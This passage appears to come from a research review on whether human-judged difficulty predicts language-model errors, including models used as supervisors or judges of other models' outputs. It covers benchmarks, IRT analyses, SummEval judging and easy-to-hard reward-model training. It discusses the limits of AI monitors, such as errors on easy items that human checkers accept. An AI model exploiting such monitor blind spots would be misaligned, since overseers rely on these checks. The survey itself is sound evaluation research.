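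They used five kinds of task and chose a feature of each that makes its items harder for people.

| Task | What the model has to do | What makes an item harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | add two numbers | more digits to carry |
| Anagrams | rearrange letters into a word | more letters |
| Locality | name a city near a given place | a less well-known city |
| Science | answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to advanced | people's own estimates |
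| Transformations | rearrange or reformat information, such as a date | more text and more changes |

The researchers then asked people how likely a person would be to get sample items right. They used the replies to convert each feature to a common scale of perceived difficulty from 0 to 100, on which a higher number means people expect more failures. An "easy" item in this study is therefore one that people expect a person to get right.

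They tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA models, and BLOOM, an open model built by an international group of researchers. Some were trained only to predict text, and others were also trained to follow instructions. They worded each task in 15 ways. In a second human study, participants saw a question with a model's answer and marked the answer as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure.

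### Errors on easy items and errors that people accept

Zhou and colleagues use the term "difficulty concordance" for how well a model's errors match people's expectations. The results on this measure were partly reassuring, because the models were less accurate on questions that people expected to be harder. Hayadan's *Chatbots are evolving, becoming more sophisticated* reports that the models did about as well as random guessing on hard science questions.

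But the models also made errors on the easiest items. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level, after an allowance for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 came closest to having an error-free range, with almost perfect results on science questions up to medium difficulty. The GPT models still failed some simple anagrams. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly on items of medium or high difficulty.

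*Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, from Universitat Politècnica de València, argues that the mismatch between human and model difficulty got worse because newer models improved on hard items but hardly at all on easy ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had predicted in 2022 that the mismatch might shrink over time.

Human checkers typically accepted between 10% and 40% of wrong answers as correct, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*, even though they could say that they were unsure. The researchers found very few ranges of difficulty in which checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, and none that held across all five tasks. The few they found were mainly easy additions and many of the anagrams, where an answer is simple to verify.

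If a model got 5% of easy items wrong and people accepted 10–40% of those wrong answers, 0.5–2% of its answers to easy items would be errors that nobody catches. People with a calculator, a map or expert knowledge would presumably catch more errors than the participants did.

Newer models also evaded questions much less often than early ones, and they were no more likely to evade hard questions than easy ones. An evasive answer is unhelpful, but unlike a confident wrong answer, it shows the user that they need to look elsewhere.

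### Why a correlation is weaker than a guarantee

Human difficulty can predict a model's errors without marking out a range where the model is safe to rely on. Suppose a model gets 4% of items wrong at the easiest of five difficulty levels, and 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% at the next four. Its error rate rises at every step, so the Spearman correlation between level and error rate is 1, the highest possible value. The correlation would still be 1 if the first figure were 0% or 9%, because it depends only on the order of the error rates. It therefore can't guarantee that the error rate on the easiest items is low enough.

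The Rasch model leads to the same conclusion, since the chance of a correct answer approaches 100% but never reaches it. If a language model's ability is 4 logits above an item's difficulty, its chance of success is 98.2%, or about 18 errors in 1,000 such items. Reducing that to one error in 1,000 requires a gap of about 7 logits.

Errors on easy items are also compatible with the near-zero brittleness rates on the four large exams. If each of the 21 models had missed a random 5% of the easy items, about one model would have missed the average easy item, and practically no easy item would have been missed by 11. Someone who relies on a single supervisor needs to know how often an individual model fails easy items, which Zhou and colleagues measured.

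### Objections to the study

All the models in the main study date from 2023 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The researchers replied to this objection with examples from four newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For example, o1-preview unscrambled 19 letters into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which has one m too many. The correct answer was "yummy", which Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B also missed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a very complicated question about places but missed a much simpler one whose answer was Munich.

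The researchers picked these pairs because they showed the effect, so we can't use them to estimate how often o1-preview fails on short anagrams. Most of the answers also came from public chat interfaces, where a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time.

Five tasks are also a narrow basis for a general claim about reliability. Addition and anagrams depend on single digits and letters, which can be hard for language models to handle. A model with a calculator could solve all the addition problems. None of the tasks involves judging another model's answer, so the error rates don't directly apply to an AI supervisor.

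A third objection is that some of the prompts are unusual ways to ask a question. A model that solved every easy item in 14 of the wordings and none in the fifteenth would average only 93%. That average would hide the safe range available to a user with a good prompt. But finding a good prompt isn't simple, because a wording that works well on complex items can still produce wrong answers on simple ones, as Universitat Politècnica de València reports. A developer who chooses a supervisor's prompt by its results on hard items should therefore test it on easy ones too.

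### Whether newer models have an error-free range

Mistakes in answer keys make this hard to establish, because even a perfect model would score below 100%. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored well, including GSM8K. They read every question that at least one of several leading models had missed, corrected wrong keys and removed flawed questions. On most of the benchmarks, over half of the apparent model failures were due to these errors in the benchmark.

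The rest were real errors. On most of the cleaned sets, none of the leading models of January 2025 got every question right. One item says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink" and asks what "it" refers to. Most of the models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, chose the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one over 85% of the time.

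The researchers call these tasks simple because of their content, such as elementary word problems, not because of people's measured error rates. The cleaned sets contain only 100 to 274 questions each, so even a perfect score would not rule out rare errors. A model that fails one question in 200 on average has a 37% chance of getting 200 in a row right.

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested every problem up to a given size instead of sampling. The "zero-error horizon" is the largest size up to which a model solves every problem. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

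| Task | Largest size without an error | An error at the next size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | both numbers up to 126 | gives 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414 |
| Deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s | 4 digits | says that 11000 does |
| Deciding whether brackets match | 10 brackets | says that a string of 11 does |
| Finding the fewest colours for a network so that no linked points match | 4 points | answers 3 instead of 2 |

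Most people would find 127 × 82 hard to do in their heads, so that error is little evidence about items that are easy for people. Counting two 1s is easy for them, so an error there is more relevant. An odd number of brackets can never match, so anyone who knows that can reject the string of 11 without looking at the order.

These results come from one fixed prompt per task. For multiplication, the model had to answer with only the number, and the tests allowed no tools. Sato reports that a version of GPT-5.2 with reasoning often made the bracket mistake too, but this comes from informal trials in the web interface. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, the multiplication horizon varied between 26 and 43 across five wordings of the same prompt. A range that is error-free with one prompt may therefore contain errors with another.

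Sato argues that average accuracy can hide such gaps. In multiplication, for example, there are 16,129 products in which both numbers are at most 127. If 127 × 82 were the only one that GPT-5.2 got wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 6% chance of including it. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but the smaller one made its first error at size 34 and the larger one at 43. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got every product up to 20 × 20 right but answered 42 for 1 × 21.

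Other results are more favourable to reasoning models. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025), most of the newer reasoning models gave no wrong answers on the simplest colouring problems (four points and two colours). The others erred at most 1–2% of the time. On harder colouring problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got over 10% of the solvable ones wrong when they were in mathematical form and over 20% when they were about friends. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, made no errors on the mathematical version and two in 2,500 attempts on the version about friends.

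A model can thus have an error-free range on a narrow task, at least under the conditions of one test, but none of these experiments found a range that holds across tasks and wordings. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2, including GPT-6 Astra, so these results can't rule out such a range for the best models of late 2026.

### Whether errors still follow human difficulty

Some later work has supported the other half of the finding, that models do better on items people find easier. *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025) compared the accuracy of models that handle both text and images with people's measured accuracy. On three types of text reasoning, every model did worse on the items that more people had missed. On visual reasoning, the models' accuracy was roughly the same at all levels of human difficulty, so choosing items that people find easy would have made little difference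 to how often a model was right.

The pattern also appeared in professional questions. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested AI systems on questions about the EU's AI Act that annotators had rated for difficulty. Correctness tended to fall as rated difficulty rose, with a moderate correlation.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that human difficulty became a poorer guide to which problems models would fail as the models reasoned more. The study used competition mathematics problems from *Easy2Hard-Bench*, where difficulty is based on people's results, and models solved more of the problems that people find hard as they reasoned more. Their internal activations still contained a good estimate of human difficulty, and the length of their reasoning tracked human difficulty more closely than their own chance of failure. Long reasoning is therefore an unreliable sign that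 a supervisor will make a mistake, since it may only mean that people would find the item hard.

Saturation could explain part of this divergence, as on the medical licensing exam, but *KCSAT-ML* (2026) suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. The dataset covers ten years of mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, with error rates from the students who sat it nationwide. Extra reasoning changed which questions models solved as well as how many. It helped with some of the hardest questions, but in other cases it led to overthinking and made results worse. A supervisor that passes human-easy items at one reasoning setting could therefore fail some of them at another. The researchers had turned the questions into short-answer items, so the students and models didn't answer in quite the same format.

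### Measuring what an item demands

A single difficulty score can't show why an item is hard. For example, if ten easy additions are marked as one item, a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, although no sum is harder than the others.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the earlier Nature study, replaced the single score with 18 scales. They cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, several fields of knowledge, how unusual the item is, and how much time a competent person would need for it. Written rubrics define the levels, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the agreed ratings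 of five people.

The researchers then ran 15 models on the items and estimated each model's ability on every scale. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the item demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. This method explains how a model can solve a problem that most people find hard and fail one they find easy, if the two problems make different demands.

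A model's ability on a scale is the difficulty level at which it has a 50% chance of success when the other demands are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should fail about half the items at that level and a smaller share of easier ones. A model's ability therefore doesn't define a range of difficulty in which its answers are safe to accept unchecked.

The demand levels help predict which individual items a model will get right. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that an item the model gets right receives a higher predicted score than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table compares a predictor based on the demand levels with a Llama model trained to predict success from the text of each question.

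| | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels, predicting GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Demand levels, predicting o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Demand levels, average over 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained Llama model, average over 15 models | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, reports in its summary, *ADeLe*, that predictions for models such as GPT-4o are about 88% accurate on new tasks. That figure appears to be the 0.88 in the first column, which is not the share of correct predictions and applies to familiar tasks.

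The researchers, who now call themselves the ADeLe Team, acknowledge that much more powerful models have appeared since they developed the scales. The benchmarks contain few items hard enough to challenge o1, which answered 84% of the items correctly. People could use the predictions to decide which of a supervisor's judgments to check first. But on an unfamiliar benchmark, if one item that o1 got right were paired with one it got wrong, the predictor would give the higher score to the one it got wrong about 29% of the time.

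## Language models as judges of summaries and short answers

In most of the experiments so far, language models answered questions, but an AI supervisor judges answers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared the cases that are hard for people to judge with those that are hard for models to judge.

They used SummEval, a public set of 1,600 machine-written summaries in which 16 summarisation systems each cover the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

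- coherence, or how well the sentences fit together
- consistency, or whether the article supports the facts in the summary
- fluency, or how well written the individual sentences are
- relevance, or whether the summary covers the important points.

Each combination of a summary and a dimension is one case, for a total of 6,400. Cong and colleagues had 17 open-weight models rate the same cases on the same scale. Each model saw the article, the summary and a description of the dimension, and had to reply with only a number.

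### How residual hardness works

A case with low ratings isn't necessarily hard to judge, because everyone may agree that the summary is bad. Two raters can also give different ratings to an easy case if one of them is stricter about everything. To separate these effects from hardness, the researchers used the many-facet Rasch model, which extends the basic Rasch model to rating scales and adds terms for the rater and the dimension:

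ln(P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c)) = quality - rater severity - dimension severity - threshold c

The left side is the log-odds of one rating rather than the rating just below it. Each of the four steps from 1 to 5 has its own threshold, and a higher threshold makes that step harder to reach.

Suppose the thresholds are -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a summary's quality is 1 logit higher than the two severities combined. The expected rating, which is the average of the five possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, is then about 3.9. For a rater who is 1 logit stricter, it is 3.0. If the first rater gives a 4 and the second a 3, their disagreement doesn't indicate a hard case, because both ratings are about what the model predicts.

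Residual hardness is the average distance between a case's actual and expected ratings. If the expected rating is 4 for each of four raters and they give 5, 5, 3 and 3, the hardness is 1. If they all give 4, it is 0. Cong and colleagues fitted the Rasch model separately to the people's and the language models' ratings, so each case has one hardness value for people and another for language models.

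### Agreement on quality but not on hardness

The table shows Spearman correlations between the values for people and those for models. Quality has one value per summary, while hardness has one per case.

| Raters compared | Quality | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All eight people and all 17 models | 0.371 | 0.089 |
| All eight people and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.408 | 0.039 |
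| The three experts and the same seven models | 0.688 | 0.092 |

The larger models ranked the summaries much as the experts did, but how hard a case was for these models was almost uncorrelated with how hard it was for the experts. Leaving out the ten smallest models didn't raise the hardness correlation, so weak judges are not the main reason it is low. Leaving out the crowd workers greatly raised the quality correlation, which suggests that their ratings had obscured much of the agreement between experts and models.

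The result also held under other changes to the analysis. The hardness correlation was 0.104 when the researchers fitted one Rasch model to all the ratings, and 0.073 when they left out raters who didn't fit the model well. It rose to 0.176 when they averaged hardness over the four dimensions of each summary, still less than half the correlation for quality.

### Consistency and coherence

Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a group if its hardness was above that group's median. They found that it was disproportionately hard for models to judge whether a summary is faithful to the article, and for people to judge whether it is coherent. The last column of the table shows how many cases would be easy for people and hard for models if the two kinds of hardness were unrelated within each dimension.

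| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for models | Easy for people, hard for models | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% | 35.7% | 36.8% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% | 12.1% | 14.9% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% | 22.3% | 23.7% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% | 23.4% | 25.0% |

Half of all cases are hard for each group by definition, so the 74.7% means that consistency has far more than its share of the cases that are hard for models. It doesn't mean that models misjudge three quarters of the consistency cases. The researchers suggest that consistency is hard for models because it requires checking each claim against the article. Coherence requires an overall impression, and people may apply different standards to it.

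In total, 1,494 cases (23.3%) were easy for people and hard for models. This is slightly below the 25% expected if the two measures were unrelated, so the number alone is not evidence of a special kind of case on which models fail. How easy a case was for people only weakly predicted how easy it was for models. About 47% of the cases that were easy for people were hard for models, compared with 53% of those that were hard for people. Under a stricter definition, which counted only cases in the easiest quarter for people and the hardest quarter for models, there were 349 such cases, compared with 400 expected by chance.

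The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict which cases would be easy for people and hard for models. Its inputs were the words and lengths of the article and summary, the number of digits and negations, and whether the system had copied sentences from the article or written new ones. Its AUROC was 0.631, where guessing would give 0.5. It did best on relevance, with 0.717. For consistency, its most influential features included the number of digits and negations, which fits the idea that models have trouble checking factual details.

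This signal is weak, and it weakened further on articles the classifier hadn't seen in training. It may also have little to do with the mismatch itself, because the classifier can do better than chance just by recognising cases that are easy for people. For example, 38.9% of cases were hard for people when the summary consisted of copied sentences, compared with 53.7% when the system wrote its own.

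### Disagreement, error and noise

Residual hardness does not measure error against a known truth, which is its main limitation. If all 17 models miss a false claim and give the summary the high consistency rating that the Rasch model predicts, the case counts as easy for them even though they are all wrong.

A case can also count as hard when all the raters agree. The Rasch model gives each summary a single quality value for all four dimensions, so a well-written summary with a serious factual error may have an expected consistency rating of 4. If every rater spots the error and gives a 2, the hardness is 2, twice that of the earlier example, where the raters disagreed. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that hardness can reflect disagreement, a poor fit or some pattern the Rasch model leaves out.

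Hardness for people mostly reflected disagreement, with a Spearman correlation of -0.83 to -0.87 between hardness and a measure of how closely raters agreed on a case. The correlation was weaker for models, at -0.37 to -0.62. Part of the mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for models may therefore arise because the same formula measures somewhat different things in the two groups.

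Differences in how models interpret "consistency" could also explain the high figure for that dimension. If some models lower the rating for leaving out a fact and others only for getting one wrong, their ratings will be far from the expected ones throughout the dimension. The researchers tested for such effects by giving each rater a separate severity on each dimension. The overall correlation between human and model hardness stayed low, at 0.122, but the researchers don't report how many consistency cases were still hard for models.

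Noise lowers the hardness correlation too. The human hardness of a case rests on eight ratings, or three in the comparison with experts. A summary's quality rests on four times as many, because raters scored it on four dimensions. The effect of noise on a correlation is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability for people × reliability for models)

where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not noise. For quality, the reliabilities were 0.86 for people and 0.95 for models. The researchers don't give them for hardness. If they were 0.3 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.21 would look like 0.089.

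For the true hardness correlation to match the 0.371 for quality, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.24. In the comparison with experts, they would have to be about 0.13 for the true correlation to be 0.688. The hardness values would then be almost pure noise, so noise probably explains only part of the gap. The best check would be to compare hardness values from two separate groups of people, as He-Yueya and colleagues did for the difficulty of test questions, but eight raters are too few to do that well.

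### Larger judges and small changes to the prompt

None of the 17 judges had more than 14 billion parameters, and none could reason before answering, so the results may not apply to a strong supervisor. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven more widely used models on SummEval and several other sets of cases. They examined whether a judge's ratings stay stable when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter, but they didn't compare hardness. They made three variants of each prompt, one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks and one with synonyms for five words.

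They then fitted the graded response model, another IRT model for ratings:

P(rating of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(-a × (quality - threshold k)))

A summary has the same quality under all four versions of the prompt, but each version has its own thresholds and its own value of a. The value of a determines how sharply the ratings separate good summaries from bad ones.

Choi and colleagues took two measures from the fit. The first, prompt variation, is based on the spread in quality among summaries that received the same rating. It measures how much this spread differs between versions of the prompt, as a fraction of the average spread, and the researchers accept values up to 0.10. The second is the reliability of the quality estimates, which should be at least 0.70. The table gives both measures for the two dimensions on which Cong and colleagues found the largest mismatch.

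| Model | Consistency: prompt variation | Consistency: reliability | Coherence: prompt variation | Coherence: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
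| Llama 4 Scout | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

Four of the seven models fell short of the reliability standard on consistency, whereas all seven reached at least 0.81 on each of the other three dimensions. Choi and colleagues describe reliability on SummEval as consistently high, overlooking this exception. The result supports the finding that models are weak on factual consistency, and extends it to larger models. But a judge can have low reliability without judging badly. If it gives nearly every summary the top rating for consistency, perhaps rightly, there is little variation to measure, as with saturated items on a test.

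Across the four dimensions, only nine of the 28 combinations of model and dimension met both standards. A person would hardly change a rating because of an extra line break, so sensitivity to the prompt could make a model fail on a case that people find easy. However, the measure applies to a whole dimension and doesn't identify which cases' ratings changed.

More detailed instructions and written reasoning made some judges more stable, but not all. In ratings of how natural dialogue replies sounded, GPT-4o's prompt variation fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when it also reasoned in writing. GPT-4o-mini's variation rose from 0.21 to 0.47 when the researchers added reasoning to the detailed instructions. Cong and colleagues' prompt, which allowed no reasoning, may therefore have made some of their judges look more erratic than they would be in practice.

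### Marking children's short answers

Two people often mark the same short exam answer, so researchers can compare how well people agree with each other and how well models agree with people. *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a meta-analysis by Michael Hardy, found no reliable link between the two. It combined 890 results from eight studies, all of which used the same ten questions, five in science and five in reading, from a public set of schoolchildren's answers. Each result is the performance of one model, trained or prompted in a particular way, on one question.

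The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 - (squared disagreement observed / squared disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one.

Hardy then used the agreement between human markers on each question to predict a model's agreement with the human marks, controlling for the model's type and size, the subject, and differences between studies and training methods. On a transformed scale, the coefficient for human agreement was 0.00, with a 95% interval from -0.27 to 0.28.

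That interval is wide. For example, if human agreement rises from 0.80 on one question to 0.97 on another, a model with agreement of 0.60 on the first could have agreement anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75 on the second. The estimate is imprecise despite the 890 results because they cover only ten questions, and so only ten values of human agreement. The lack of a clear link is still a little surprising. When people disagree about an answer, its mark is partly arbitrary, so a model would match such marks less often even if it graded every question equally well.

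The clearest example is a question that asks pupils to name one character trait of Rose, a girl in a story, and give a supporting detail. Human markers agreed almost perfectly (0.968), more than on any other question. GPT-4 reached only 0.495, and the best system, which researchers had trained for this task, reached 0.734. Instead of a trait, some pupils gave a passing emotion ("frustrated") or an action ("helping"). People easily recognised the difference, but models often accepted these answers. The models hardly improved when Hardy gave them the whole story, more detailed instructions and a prompt to reason, although he describes these trials as anecdotal.

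Hardy offers three explanations for why models and people find different questions hard to mark:

- **Spelling.** Children often spell words as they sound. People can usually work out what they mean, but such spellings are rare in the text that models learn from.
- **Tokenization.** An unusual spelling breaks into unfamiliar tokens, the chunks in which models read text. Models with a medium-sized vocabulary of tokens tended to agree best with people.
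- **Meaning.** Models agreed less with people on the reading questions, which depend on interpretation, than on the science questions, where the right terms can be enough.

The difference between reading and science appeared in every version of the analysis, so the explanation based on meaning has the most support. The evidence for the other two explanations is indirect. Hardy didn't test whether models mark badly spelled answers less accurately than well-spelled ones, and vocabulary size is hard to separate from other differences between model families. He warns that the direction of his estimates can be trusted but their size can't.

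The results also come from old models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1 mini. Researchers had trained the models behind 400 of the 890 results on these questions, and people rarely use a general AI supervisor that way. The Rose example is good evidence that a question can be easy for people to mark and hard for GPT-4, but current models may mark it correctly.

### Errors measured against experts' labels

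In an earlier study, *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models of similar size grade students' science answers. The models saw the question, a reference answer and the student's answer, and chose one of five labels: correct, partially correct but incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant or outside the subject. The study avoids the main weakness of residual hardness because it compares the models' choices with trusted labels that experts had already given every answer.

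The researchers treated each student answer as an item and each language model as a test taker. A language model got an item right if it chose the experts' label. They fitted a Rasch model with an extra term for language models that are unusually good or bad at a particular question. Difficulties fitted to one half of the language models correlated at about 0.79 with those fitted to the other half. Language models therefore largely agree on which answers are hard to grade, and eight or nine are enough to measure this difficulty fairly well when there is a correct label.

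Average scores hid large differences between graders. Among the second-hardest fifth of answers about basic electricity, OpenChat-3.5 graded 67.2% correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B got almost none right. On the hardest fifth of answers from a broader set of science topics, Gemma-3-12B graded 16.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%. Accuracy had to fall on harder answers because the researchers sorted the answers by these same models' errors, but it fell more steeply for some models than for others. Models whose accuracy fell steeply on one of the two datasets usually had a similar drop on the other.

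As answers got harder to grade, models increasingly mislabelled answers from every other category as partially correct, and they often marked partially correct answers as fully correct. The hardest answers tended to differ in meaning from the reference answer or from other students' answers. Answer length made almost no difference. None of these features correlated with difficulty much above 0.3, so most of what makes an answer hard to grade remains unexplained.

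A teacher might see at once that an oddly worded answer is right, which would make the answer easy for people to grade and hard for models. We can't confirm this from the study because it has no measure of how hard the answers were for people to grade. Some of the hardest answers may also have doubtful labels, as Vendrow and colleagues found in older benchmarks. To find out, researchers would need several teachers to grade the same answers independently and a separate panel to establish the correct labels.

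### Cases that divide people

Other recent studies do find that models agree less with human labels on the items that divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined texts that people had sorted into categories for research. Models agreed much less with a human coder on texts where other coders had disagreed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. When three or four people rather than two had chosen the most common label, a model's agreement with it rose from 0.34 to 0.38 on a graded scale and from 0.755 to 0.80 on a yes-or-no scale.

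Some of the drop in agreement on disputed cases is unavoidable. If two of three people choose label A and one chooses B, a model that answers A matches a randomly chosen person only two thirds of the time. If all three choose A, the same answer matches every time. Lower agreement on disputed cases is therefore weak evidence that they are harder for models.

Two other results don't have this problem because they rely on the models' answers alone. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that models disagreed with one another much more often on the texts that divided people. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models questions about court opinions and let them answer that it was hard to say. Models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. In both studies, ambiguity in the material is a likely cause of both the disagreement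 among people and the disagreement or uncertainty among models.

These results are compatible with models failing on cases that people find easy. An ambiguous text can divide both people and models, but a model can also misjudge a clear text for reasons that don't affect people, such as a child's spelling. The task may also matter, because sorting texts into categories leaves less room for personal standards than rating a summary from 1 to 5. Ambiguity in the text may therefore account for more of the disagreement about categories.

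A model's accuracy on the cases where people agree is more useful to anyone who validates a supervisor on such cases. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, which is larger than any of the SummEval judges in the Cong study, labelled how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. Where two human annotators had agreed, it matched them on 84–96% of cases for most types of label. It matched them on only 44.9% for a label with four options that described what became of the chatbot's original claim. When the researchers merged the options into keeping or dropping the claim, the figure rose to 85.2%, so most of the errors were confusions between options that were merged. The human annotators often disagreed about this label too, so some of their agreement may have been due to chance.

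## Evaluators trained on easy items and tested on hard ones

Developers can train a supervisor on items that people can label and hope that it also works on items they can't. Discussions of this approach often confuse the claim that training on easy items improves a model's performance on hard ones with the claim that a good score on easy items predicts a good score on hard ones. Anyone who tests a supervisor on items that are easy for people relies on the second claim, but most of the experiments test only the first.

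*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model on mathematics problems, of which only the easier ones came with human answers. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easier problems and from 12.2% to 14.9% on the harder ones. The training seems to have helped a little with the harder problems, but the model still failed about 85% of them, and no one could have predicted that from its accuracy on the easier ones.

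### Reward models for harder mathematics

Sun and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems labeled by difficulty from 1 to 5. The labels are ratings, not measured human error rates. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. For hard problems, the training data included the questions but not the solutions or answers. The published accuracies imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard.

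The experiment used two kinds of model, both built from Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. A solver writes solutions, and an evaluator, also called a reward model, scores them. Some evaluators learn to predict whether the final answer is right, and others whether each step is right. The best evaluator was trained to do both.

The researchers used the evaluator to hold a weighted vote among many sampled solutions to a problem. Each solution's vote for its final answer has a weight equal to its score, whereas an ordinary majority vote counts every solution equally. One level 5 problem asks for the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The wrong answer, 36 metres, got 139 votes, and the correct answer, 10 metres, got 99. The weighted vote chose 10 metres because the scores of its solutions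 added up to 23.7, compared with 11.3 for 36 metres.

The larger solver, trained only on easy problems, got 46.0% of the test problems right with a majority vote over 256 solutions. The best result with an evaluator was 52.5%, using 1,024 solutions. Part of that gain may come from the extra solutions, since increasing them from 16 to 256 had already raised the majority vote's accuracy from 40.8% to 46.0%. The advantage of weighted voting was larger on hard problems than on easy ones, and Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than solvers do.

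A bigger gain on hard problems doesn't show that the evaluator is as accurate on them as on easy ones. If a majority vote already solves 90% of the easy problems, an evaluator can add at most 10 percentage points there. If the majority vote solves 30% of the hard problems, an evaluator could add 15 points while making more mistakes than it did on the easy ones.

The solvers also lost little from the lack of hard training problems, though they did badly on hard problems whatever they had trained on. With one set of training solutions, the smaller solver solved 12.2% of the hard test problems after training on easy problems, 9.9% after training on all levels and 13.0% after training only on hard ones. With another set, the figures were 14.9%, 13.7% and 15.3%. The largest difference within either set is about eight problems.

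The researchers measured the smaller evaluators' accuracy on individual solutions, but not separately for each difficulty level. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, where guessing would give 50%, the combined evaluator judged 74.4% correctly. An evaluator can therefore improve a vote among hundreds of solutions while misjudging about one in four. A supervisor that judges a single answer has no other solutions to compensate for its mistakes.

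The evaluator could also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, including on hard problems without known answers. The table shows results for the smaller solver with both sets of training solutions.

| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| First set, no reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Rewards from answers to easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Evaluator's rewards as well, on all problems | 45.4% | 14.9% |
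| Second set, no reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Rewards from answers to easy problems | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Evaluator's rewards as well, on all problems | 53.8% | 16.0% |

Nearly all the improvement was on easy problems. With the second set, the whole procedure led to only about three more hard problems being solved. The paper stresses that the final model scored 34.0% overall, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all levels, but the difference is five problems out of 500.

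One variant is a small counterexample to the claim about prediction. When the researchers applied a different reinforcement learning method to all problems with the second set, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 49.6% on easy problems and fell from 14.9% to 10.7% on hard ones. Anyone choosing between the two solvers by their accuracy on easy problems would have picked the one that solved about 11 fewer hard problems.

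### Why an evaluator might carry over better than a solver

Sun and colleagues start from the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Many of the steps in a solution to a hard problem could also appear in a solution to an easy one. An evaluator that has learned to spot a wrong unit conversion can spot one in a longer solution, even if it could never have found that solution itself. Evaluators trained only on final answers also seem to learn to judge steps, because their scores agreed more closely with those of the step-by-step evaluators than with the final-answer labels they had trained on.

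If this explanation is right, evaluators trained on easy problems should do best on hard problems that use familiar steps. They should do less well on problems that need a new idea, because at least one step is unlike anything in the training set. The evaluators did best on algebra and precalculus and worst on counting and probability, where the difficulty is perhaps more in choosing the right approach.

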